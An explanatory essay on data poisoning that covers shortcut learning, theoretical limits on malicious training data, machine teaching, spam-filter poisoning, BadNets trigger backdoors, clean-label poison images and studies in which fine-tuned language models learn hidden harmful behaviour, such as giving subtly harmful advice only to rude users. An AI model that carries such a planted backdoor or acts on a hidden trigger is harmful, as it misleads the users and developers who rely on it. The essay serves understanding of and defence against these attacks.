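# Whether training data chosen by malicious people would teach AI systems harmful behaviour

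## What a system learns from the examples it is shown

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer's behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. People collect examples of a task, called the training set, and an automatic procedure called training searches for a rule that fits them. Spam filters and the language models behind chatbots both work this way. The curator of a training set is whoever decides what goes into it and under what labels, such as a company's data team or a contractor. If the text is taken from the web, anyone who publishes a page is also, in some small part, a curator.

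Someone who chose training data to do harm would not need to change the system's code. How much harm the examples alone could do depends on what the system learns from them, and a very small system is enough to show most of how that learning works.

### Daisies and roses

Suppose someone wants a program that tells daisies from roses in photographs. The usual method is supervised learning, which Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* explains using cats as its example. A person first gives each photograph the correct label, "daisy" or "rose". The model is a formula that takes a photograph as a list of numbers and produces a label. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021) gives the smallest case, the line y = ax + b, where each choice of a and b is a different rule. A large neural network has billions of parameters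 instead of two.

The parameters start out random, so the first answers are guesses. An error function measures how far the answers are from the labels. The training procedure then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the model labels nearly all its training photographs correctly.

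Reproducing the answers in the training set is of little use by itself, since a person already knew them. Generalisation, which is how the trained system handles photographs that were not in the training set, matters more. The curator chooses the training examples, and good performance should carry over, according to Quanta, to new examples that are not too unlike them.

A system trained on 500 photographs of daisies on lawns and 500 of roses in vases could learn to tell the flowers apart by their petals or by the background. Both rules label all 1,000 photographs correctly, so the error is zero either way and provides no basis for replacing one rule with the other. If someone then submits a photograph of a daisy in a vase, the petal rule gives "daisy" and the background rule gives "rose". The training photographs don't determine which rule the system should have learned.

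When several rules fit the examples equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some rules over others, determines which one it learns. People have such biases too. In the main essay, Cotra describes a set of red objects of one shape, all called "thneebs", and asks which of two new objects is also a thneeb, one of the same shape in another colour or a red one of another shape. Most people choose by shape, while neural networks usually choose by colour. Cotra points out that the network has made no logical mistake, because its starting assumptions differ from ours and the examples do not contradict them.

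In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell the shapes apart by their position, and when the researchers moved them around, it did no better than chance. The researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut because it fits the training examples but relies on something other than what the curator claims to teach. A network designed to respond to local patterns wherever they occur could not have learned this particular shortcut, so the result depended on the network's design as well as on the data.

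### What fifty exceptions change

If 50 of the photographs are replaced with 25 of daisies in vases and 25 of roses on lawns, the petal rule still scores 1,000 out of 1,000, but the background rule drops to 950. The petal rule now has the lower error, though this may not solve the problem.

It may not be. A third rule, "judge by the background, and remember these 50 photographs", also scores 1,000, and it will still call the next daisy in a vase a rose. Whether training ends up there depends partly on how costly the alternatives are. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training set. For a rule p and N examples, the length to minimise is

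L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. With no exceptions, D is zero for both flower rules and the simpler one wins however many photographs there are. With 5% exceptions, D for the background rule is about 0.29 bits, or 286 bits over 1,000 photographs, which is roughly what it takes to list the exceptions. If the petal rule needs 200 more bits to write down than the background rule, it is now the cheaper choice. If it needs 400 more, the background rule survives until the set reaches about 1,400 photographs. (The 200 and the 400 are made up for illustration; nobody knows the cost of "petals" in bits.) Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits switched from colour to shape much as the formula predicts. More data is not a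 cure-all, though. The same theory predicts that with enough of it a learner may also pick up complicated cues, such as watermarks, that fail elsewhere.

The flower example has a close counterpart in real photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly, including those 56, and 97.3% of new images drawn from the same mixture. But it classified only 60.0% of new images correctly for the worst-performing combination of bird and background, so it had learned little from the exceptions that it could apply to new images.

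Larger models can make this worse. In a follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave the rare images extra weight in training and varied the size of the model. A small model, which could not memorise everything, misclassified 26.6% of the images in the group it did worst on. For models large enough to fit every training image, the figure was at least 42.4%. Discarding most of the typical images helped the large models more than giving the rare ones extra weight. This suggests that 50 exceptions might teach the flower recogniser more about petals among 50 ordinary photographs than among 950. A curator who cannot keep the exceptions out could try to outnumber them by adding more ordinary photographs.

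These networks are small by present standards. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 much larger models that answer questions about images for the same fault. For instance, a model can answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in sunshine. The best model answered 51% of multiple-choice questions correctly on generated images containing such a misleading feature, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. The test shows that the weakness persisted in models of 2024 and 2025, but because the researchers built it from known failures, it gives little indication of how often the weakness matters in everyday use.

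### Three malicious curators

Nobody in these experiments meant any harm. A malicious curator could poison the data in at least three ways, by adding, removing or altering training examples so that the trained system serves the curator's purpose. This is called data poisoning.

One curator uses only genuine photographs with correct labels but leaves out every daisy in a vase. An inspector who checked all 1,000 pictures one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them. Hospitals have produced this sort of set by accident. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and then relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

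Another curator labels all the yellow roses "daisy" and labels everything else correctly. The simplest rule that fits these examples includes "yellow means daisy", so the system seems competent until someone shows it a yellow rose. If the curator had swapped every label, the first user would have noticed. False labels scattered at random would probably have less effect, since they form no pattern for the system to learn. This method's weakness is that anyone who knows flowers can spot the false labels in the training set.

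The third curator adds a small blue dot to one corner of fifty of the rose photographs and labels them "daisy". The rule that fits these examples is "judge by the petals, unless there is a blue dot". The dot is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is planted in training and doesn't appear without the trigger. The curator can later pass off any flower as a daisy by adding a dot. Networks learn marks like this readily because they tend to pick up whatever feature is easiest. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) discusses a deliberate use of the same tendency, in which images carry noise so easy to learn that models trained on them do terribly on ordinary images.

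Testing can miss all of this, because developers commonly split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so the same curator supplies both. If the selecting curator supplies 200 test photographs, again with daisies on lawns and roses in vases, the background rule gets all 200 right. On a fair test, with half of each flower in each setting, it would get 100 right, no better than guessing. The lying curator's test photographs carry the same false labels, so calling a yellow rose a daisy counts as correct. The blue-dot system also passes, whether or not the test photographs have dots.

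Such a test can even favour models that rely on the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by their accuracy on validation data with the same flaw as the training data, and the selected models relied heavily on the shortcut and did consistently poorly on the exceptions. Independent test photographs would expose the background rule if somebody thought to include a daisy in a vase, but they would expose the blue dot only if somebody guessed that the dot mattered.

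### The pattern and the motive

If a careless photographer who likes lawns happened to deliver exactly the 1,000 pictures that the curator would have selected, training on either set from the same starting parameters would give the same recogniser. Training uses the pixels and labels, which do not contain the curator's reasons for choosing them. Malice can therefore affect the system only by changing which examples it gets, and good intentions do not protect it if the examples are the same.

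A flower recogniser cannot become malicious either. It only outputs one of two words. Its answers can be wrong in a way that suits somebody, but it has no aims to corrupt, because sorting flowers does not require whatever is needed to have a goal.

A training set of photographs contains no trace of why the curator left out the vases, but text records people's motives. Emails, novels, forum quarrels and court transcripts are full of people deceiving, helping and threatening others, and explaining why.

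### How language models learn from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model is given the beginning of a document, usually from the web, and has to predict what comes next. The training loop is the same as in the flower example, except that nobody needs to write labels, because the next word is the label. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet suited to practical use.

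Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding multiplication. Continuing a story about David, who has been asked to recommend a colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, requires modelling David's desires and what he might do about them. On their account, pretraining produces something like an author who can write a huge number of characters, which they call personas. The model learns these personas from text and can act them out, and each one shapes its answers on many subjects.

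Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here conversations in which an assistant answers well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also lists training on human ratings of answers and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Each stage needs its own data and so has its own curator. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a language model whose training data is public, and its developers built new datasets for every stage.

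Later training apparently does not entirely replace what the earlier text taught. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined patterns of internal activity associated with four character traits. In Olmo 3, these patterns were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished assistant. Although the study covered only those four traits, its result fits a hypothesis set out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), that post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers in the pretraining text, and that the assistant's values come with those fragments.

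### Wrong answers, hidden behaviour, harmful dispositions

Bad training data could affect a language model in three different ways. The mildest is that the model gives wrong answers. A model that has read many false statements about a medicine may repeat them, much as the recogniser gets yellow roses wrong. Wrong answers can harm people, but the model's conduct on other subjects need not change.

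A language model can learn harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for advice turns insulting and the helper responds with subtly harmful suggestions, still in a friendly tone. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories only. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite, so a safety test with only polite users would have missed the behaviour. The test topics did not appear in the stories, and all the characters were human, so the model had learned something more general than a phrase.

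The most serious result would be a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to behave badly across many unrelated situations, or a harmful goal that the model pursues across them. Evidence for either has to show the behaviour spreading across such situations. A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* gives a harmless example of how a tendency can spread. Characters in the training stories gave good advice and showed dislike of spreadsheet work only through body language, never by refusing or complaining. Kimi-K2.6, trained on these stories, became less likely to pick spreadsheet tasks when offered a choice.

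Marks and colleagues propose a reason why harmful behaviour might also spread beyond the training examples. They argue that training an assistant on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code can make the assistant more malicious in general. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. If they are even partly right, a language model can pick up from its examples what kind of person probably wrote them.

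## The malicious teacher in theory and early experiments, 1985 to 2018

The mathematical study of malicious training data began in the 1980s. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning that theorists still use. A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule, each with its correct label. It succeeds if it will probably end up with a rule that gives wrong answers on no more than some small share ε of new cases. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), Valiant considered what happens when an enemy supplies some of the examples.

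In this version, every time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary can pick any example and attach any label. It knows the true rule and the learner's progress, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant found methods that could learn certain simple rules despite a low rate of such errors. He also raised the possibility that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

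### How many bad examples are too many

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved Valiant's suspicion right and calculated the limit. Their argument needs only two rules that the learner might plausibly reach. Suppose two rules for sorting flowers agree on 95% of them. The other 5% are yellow, and one rule calls them roses while the other calls them daisies. The yellow flowers are in fact roses.

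Genuine examples make up a share 1 − β of the training set, so yellow flowers with the label "rose" turn up at a rate of (1 − β) × ε, where ε is 5%. A malicious curator spends every false example on a yellow flower with the label "daisy", and those turn up at a rate of β. If the curator controls just enough examples that

β = (1 − β) × ε

then yellow flowers come with each label equally often.

Now imagine a world in which yellow flowers really are daisies and a curator falsely labels them "rose" at the same rate. The learner would receive exactly the same mixture of examples there. It has no way of telling which world it is in, so whichever rule it settles on, it will be wrong about 5% of all flowers in one of them. Solving the equation gives the limit

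β = ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the examples. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 48 would be false, and about 48 of the 952 genuine ones would show yellow roses. A curator who controls more than 4.8% of them can produce the same deadlock by being honest some of the time.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents much the same proof. It uses separate streams of positive and negative examples, but the arithmetic is the same. More data doesn't help, because a million photographs would contain about 47,600 yellow flowers with each label. More computing power or a cleverer method doesn't help either.

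Random mistakes do far less damage. If a tired worker mislabels 30% of the photographs at random, yellow flowers still carry the right label 70% of the time, and a learner with enough photographs can follow the majority label. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with an earlier result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who showed that some kinds of rule can still be learned as long as fewer than half the labels are randomly wrong. The malicious curator does more damage with 5% than the tired worker does with 30% because all the curator's false labels fall on the flowers that distinguish the two rules.

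The same inequality also shows how much tampering a learner can withstand if it considers every available rule and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true rule disagrees only with the curator's examples, which make up at most a share β of the set. A rule that is wrong about a share ε of flowers disagrees with at least (1 − β) × ε of the set. If β is smaller than (1 − β) × ε, and the set is large enough for chance variation to be negligible, the learner picks the true rule over the wrong one. A curator who controls 1% of the examples can therefore force an error of about 1% on this learner, but no more.

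*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) states that this is the best any learner can do with one fixed rule, and describes a method that halves the error by answering partly at random. For example, a learner that tosses a coin for each yellow flower will be wrong about 2.5% of all flowers in either world, whereas a fixed rule risks 5%.

Comparing every available rule can take impossibly long, though. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes another result from Kearns and Li, a general method for making fast learners robust. It tolerates a malicious share of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the learner would have needed. For a learner that needs 1,000 examples, that is 1% or less, ignoring constant factors.

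A learner can tolerate far fewer malicious errors if it sees only one kind of example. Kearns and Li proved this for rules that list required features, such as white petals and a yellow centre. If there are n possible features and the learner sees only positive examples, it can keep its own error rate to ε only if the rate of malicious errors is below ε/(n − 1). With 20 possible features and an ε of 5%, that limit is about 0.26%.

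These limits apply to the best possible learner in the worst possible circumstances. Real systems such as spam filters don't compare every conceivable rule, so they may fail with less malicious data. They may also hold up better, because real data may not contain the 5% of disputed cases that the worst case relies on. The limits also concern the total share of wrong answers, while a curator may care much more about which answers are wrong. In Valiant's version, the adversary can replace only randomly selected examples. A real curator can also choose which genuine photographs to throw away, a stronger power that theorists call "nasty noise". *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares this with Valiant's version.

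### Designing the whole training set

A curator who picks every example has a β of 1, so the limits above offer no protection. Research on this situation is called machine teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defined it as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. The teacher starts with a rule and looks for a training set that will produce it, which is the reverse of ordinary machine learning.

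Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the teacher chooses a training set D so as to minimise

distance(θ(D), θ*) + c × (number of examples in D)

where θ* is the rule that the teacher wants the learner to end up with, θ(D) is the rule that the learner actually finds when it trains on D, and c sets how much the teacher minds using extra examples. Training, which finds θ(D), is itself an optimisation problem. Each time the teacher considers changing an example, the answer to the inner problem may change too. Even simple versions are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly.

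To see how much a teacher can gain, suppose petal length alone separates the two flowers. Lengths are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Every flower below 0.5 is a daisy, and every flower above it is a rose. The learner knows that there is a boundary but not where it is, and has to find it to within 0.001.

A learner given random examples needs about 1,000 flowers, because 1,000 random flowers lie about 0.001 apart on average. A learner that can choose which flowers to ask about needs only about 10, because each question about the middle of the remaining range rules out half of it. A teacher who already knows the boundary needs only 2, a daisy at 0.4995 and a rose at 0.5005, because any learner that fits its training examples must put the boundary between them. Two examples would still be enough if the allowed error were a millionth.

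A rule's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that will teach it. This number can stay small even when the problem gets much bigger. A support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and it needs only two well-chosen examples whether each flower has one measurement or a hundred. Definitions of teaching dimension have to exclude collusion. If teacher and learner had agreed in advance on a numbering of all the possible rules and flowers, the teacher could convey rule 17 by showing flower 17, even if the flower and its label gave no evidence for that rule.

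### Honest and lying teachers

The mathematics is the same whether θ* is the correct rule or a harmful one. Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of machine teaching, in which the teacher is an attacker who starts from an existing training set and tries to change it as little as possible. They also distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who can give any example any label.

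An honest teacher, who labels every flower correctly, can still mislead the learner. Suppose the learner puts its boundary halfway between the longest daisy and the shortest rose it has seen, and the teacher shows it a daisy at 0.1 and a rose at 0.52. The learner puts the boundary at 0.31 and mistakes every daisy between 0.31 and 0.5 for a rose, so it misclassifies about 19% of flowers. As long as the learner sees one flower of each kind, an honest teacher can raise its error to at most about 25%, by showing it a daisy at 0 and a rose just above 0.5.

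A lying teacher can do more harm, even with only one false label. If the training set consists of a flower at 0.89 falsely labelled "daisy" and one at 0.91 correctly labelled "rose", the boundary moves to 0.9 and the learner misjudges 40% of flowers.

Both teachers lose most of this power if they can only add to someone else's fair collection. With 1,000 genuine flowers spread evenly along the scale, the gap between the longest daisy and the shortest rose is already about 0.001, and more true examples can only narrow it. An honest teacher's power therefore comes from leaving examples out, as the curator did by sending in no daisies in vases.

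A lying teacher who adds to the same collection needs more false examples than there are genuine ones contradicting them. Suppose the learner picks the boundary that disagrees with the fewest examples, and the teacher wants to move it from 0.5 to 0.55. There are 50 genuine roses in between, so the teacher needs 51 false daisies just below 0.55. They make up just under 4.9% of the new total of 1,051 examples, which is Kearns and Li's limit again.

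### Why the teacher has to know the learner

The examples at 0.1 and 0.52 mislead the learner because it puts its boundary midway between them. A learner with a different inductive bias might put its boundary just below the shortest rose it had seen. Given the same two examples, it would end up near 0.52 and be wrong about only 2% of flowers.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the point with straight lines. Suppose a teacher wants a learner to find the line y = x, which has a slope of 1, and the learner considers only lines through the origin. If it uses ordinary least squares, which simply finds the best fit, one true example such as x = 1, y = 1 is enough. If it uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength λ for steep slopes, one example gives it the slope

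xy / (x² + λ)

With λ = 1, the true example produces a slope of only 1/2. To teach the correct slope, the teacher has to show the learner the false example x = 1, y = 2. If λ is really 2, that example produces a slope of 2/3. So a teacher who misjudges the learner misses the target, and even a well-meaning teacher may have to use false examples with this learner.

A teacher who doesn't know λ cannot teach the slope exactly with any finite set of examples. But the teacher can give the learner a few examples, ask it for a prediction, estimate λ from the answer, and adjust the next examples. An attacker who can query the finished system could do much the same. Teaching many learners at once is harder, because a training set designed for one will generally be wrong for the others. Somebody who puts poisoned pages on the web without knowing who will train on them or how faces this problem.

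### Wine, ice and spam

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) turned the two-level problem into working attacks. They considered only learners for which the inner problem has a mathematically well-behaved solution. An attacker can then calculate how a small change to any training example would shift the learned rule, and adjust the data step by step until the rule reaches the target.

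One hypothetical attacker wanted to make alcohol appear to be the only measurement that affected a wine's quality. The data covered 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score. The attacker could alter the measurements but not the labels of good or bad. The calculated changes produced the desired rule with an effort of 370, a measure of the overall size of the alterations. A simpler attack that altered each wine separately needed 515.

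Another attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which was a useful sign of spam in a collection of 4,601 emails. The calculated attack lowered the word's frequency in the spam and raised it in the legitimate mail until it no longer helped to tell the two apart. This took an effort of 232. Removing the word from the whole collection would also have worked, but with an effort of 390.

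The last example used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates a warming climate, and the attacker wanted to hide this by making the line flat. If the attacker prefers many small changes, the best attack tilts the whole series. With a slope of 0.1, that means lowering the count for 1900 by about 5 days, raising the count for 2000 by about 5, and changing the years between by less. If the attacker wants to alter as few days as possible in total, the best attack changes only the last year, which would have to gain about 170 frozen days. Anybody who looked at the chart would notice that.

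Mei and Zhu's attackers knew exactly how the learner worked, which the paper describes as a strong assumption, and they could edit all of the data. The learners were simple. The experiments show how precisely someone in that position can choose what a system learns, but not how likely anyone is to get into that position.

Seven years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley had attacked a program that people really used, and with much less access. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they targeted SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organisation can contribute to the training set.

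SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1 based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. The attackers sent spam emails filled with ordinary words. These emails were correctly labelled as spam, so the training set contained no false labels, but training on them slightly raised the spam score of every word they contained.

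In an example with invented counts but the filter's real formula, a colleague's surname occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, so its raw score is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that include the surname raises its score to 0.83. The same number of attack emails containing a common word, one that occurs in 500 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, would raise that word's score only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack changes the scores of rare words more because there is less genuine evidence to outweigh.

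Nelson and colleagues tested this on real messages, mostly from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. They started with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails (1% of the training set) that contained the 90,000 most common words from internet discussion groups made the filter misfile 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would have switched it off. The 1% is a little misleading because the attack emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other emails together.

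If some rule available to the filter could sort all the mail correctly, the best possible learner would have missorted only about 1% of it when an attacker controlled 1% of the training examples. SpamBayes missorted about 18% of all its mail, spam and legitimate messages combined. It scores each word separately, so one attack email can damage tens of thousands of scores at once. Kearns and Li's result allows for this gap between theory and practice, and an attacker has no reason to target only systems that use the best possible method.

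Another version of the attack targeted one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attackers guessed which words it would contain and sent the victim spam with those words in it. When they sent 300 attack emails and guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. That percentage is only a rough estimate, because there were just 20 targets. This attack is the more worrying of the two because the rest of the victim's mail can still arrive as usual.

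### A sticker on a stop sign

By 2017 image recognition used deep neural networks, which have many layers of parameters. Training them was so expensive that many users paid someone else to do it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked in *BadNets* what a dishonest supplier could hide in such a network. They used the blue dot method from the flower example on copies of some of the training images.

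BadNets (2017) first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. It tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel.

They then trained networks on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, which the networks had to find and sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They used three pictures as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each picture, they trained a separate network to read a stop sign with that picture on it as a speed limit.

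| Trigger in the training set | Normal signs classified correctly | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of these networks. One who also checked accuracy on each type of sign might have noticed the bomb network, whose accuracy on normal speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

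Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was one photograph of one sign, but the trigger did work outside the data set. (They made sure no cars were around, and took the note down afterwards.)

The backdoor could survive further training. The researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer in Sweden might. The new network classified 74.9% of normal signs correctly, slightly more than one built from an American network without the backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The researchers also found groups of artificial neurons in the backdoored American network that became active only when the sticker was present. Retraining the final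 layers left these neurons in place.

A curator who supplied only the data would have had a somewhat harder job than the attackers in *BadNets*, who also ran the training. For some of the digit attacks, they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the false labels. They also made the Swedish backdoor much stronger by amplifying the neurons that detected the sticker, which no choice of photographs can do directly. Their marked images were crude, and anyone who looked through the training set would have found stop signs with stickers on them labelled "speed limit".

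### Poison images with correct labels

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed the need for both false labels and a trigger. Their attacker wants the system to misclassify one particular photograph, but cannot alter that photograph. Instead, the attacker adds images to the training set that a human expert would label correctly. The attacker wouldn't need to work for the company that trains the system. It might be enough to put the images on the web and wait for someone to collect them.

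The attack relies on the difference between what people see in an image and what a network computes from it. Just before it gives an answer, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker starts with a normal photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image x that minimises

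‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + c × ‖x − b‖²

where t is the photograph of the fish and f gives an image's features. The left-hand term is small if the network's features for x are close to those for the fish. The right-hand term is small if x still looks like the original dog, and c sets the balance between the two. The result is a picture that people see as a dog and that has the features of that particular fish. An honest worker labels it "dog". To fit that label, training has to shift the boundary between dogs and fish, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

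In their main test, the researchers took a network that Google researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs, and retrained only its last layer to separate dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each, plus one poison image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack worked every time. The network was typically more than 99% confident in its wrong answer. Its accuracy on other images, originally 99.5%, dropped by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst.

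The perfect score was partly due to the experimental setup. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable parameters and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit any label to any image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that the attack will not generally score 100% on other tasks.

A single poison image failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, because the earlier layers changed until the network no longer confused the poisoned image with the target. So the researchers used about 50 poison images made from different photographs, and blended a faint copy of the target into each at up to 30% opacity. The network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. With airplanes as targets and frogs as poison, the attack succeeded 53% of the time for random airplanes and 70% for unusual ones. The network was weak, with an accuracy of 74.5% on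 clean data, and its retraining began from parameters that the attacker already knew.

As with ridge regression, the attacker needed to know something about the victim's system. Shafahi and colleagues needed the victim's network to compute the poison, though not its training data. Many developers build on the same few public networks, which made this requirement easier to meet. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed poison images that also worked on networks the attacker had not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) then succeeded against networks trained from random parameters, although some earlier researchers had concluded that deep networks resist poisoning better than other learners.

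### What an accuracy test measures

The 1,099 trials with dogs and fish show that such an attack barely changes measured accuracy. If the model starts to misclassify one chosen photograph in a test set of 1,099, accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points. In practice the photograph would probably not be in the test set, so the attack would have no direct effect on measured accuracy. A normal test also misses the stickers on stop signs, just as it missed the blue dot.

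Nelson and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to defend their spam filter. They measured how much training on each incoming email would reduce the filter's accuracy on known mail, and excluded any email that would reduce it too much. This defence caught every dictionary email they tested. But it could not distinguish targeted-attack emails from normal spam, because the message those emails were meant to block had not arrived yet.

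By 2018, researchers had used manipulated training data to make spam filters, road-sign readers and image classifiers commit errors of the researchers' choosing, in some cases without any false labels. Attacks that ruined a system's general performance were easy to notice. But an attacker who wanted only one email blocked or one sign misread could leave the system's average performance almost unchanged, and developers normally checked the average.

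## Whether chosen examples can give a system a goal, 2008 to 2022

The spam filters and road-sign readers, like the flower recogniser, had no goals to corrupt. A program that plays a game, steers a robot or carries out tasks on a computer takes a series of steps, which can lead towards a goal. A malicious curator might hope to choose that goal as well as the program's mistakes.

### What counts as a goal

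Researchers in this area mostly define goals by behaviour. A robot has the goal of reaching the kitchen if it gets there from wherever it starts and goes round a chair in its way. A clockwork toy that rolls into the kitchen because somebody pointed it at the door does not have that goal, because a chair would stop it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if the system performs well at it in a given setting without further tuning. The system need not want anything or contain an inner representation of the goal. Its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. If a robot has only worked in a house where the fridge is in the kitchen, nobody can tell whether it is heading for the kitchen or the fridge until someone moves the fridge.

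*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a path across a 20-by-20 grid. One is that an agent is heading for a particular square, and the other is that a device is reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. When the researchers moved the target and a simulated walker still went straight to the old spot, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the walker was an agent. The probability was 7% for a walker that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised route. By this measure, a system that reliably goes to the wrong place counts as having a goal. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in environments more complicated than a grid.

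### Smiles and tanks

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly make a mistake that any human could avoid. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) with an argument about the limits of what examples can convey.

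An image of three pixels, each black or white, can take 8 forms. A concept divides those 8 images into "yes" and "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If a teacher labels 5 of the images, 8 concepts still fit, and they disagree about the other 3 images. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 2^65,536 possible forms. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. No training set could narrow these down to one, so which concept the learner acquires depends almost entirely on its inductive bias.

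Suppose the training set marks three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. Later the machine comes across a smiley face the size of a molecule. The training set is consistent with either counting it as a smile or excluding it. Hibbard's machine could easily distinguish a molecule from a face, but that doesn't determine whether the molecule should count as a smile. People exclude it because they know what they want the machine for. If they were sorting paintings, they would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, even though she is only paint.

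No one who chooses training examples can foresee every case. Yudkowsky cited Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long court battle. No number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a machine whether switching off life support was murder, because nobody there had to consider the question. He concluded that the main difficulty was communication.

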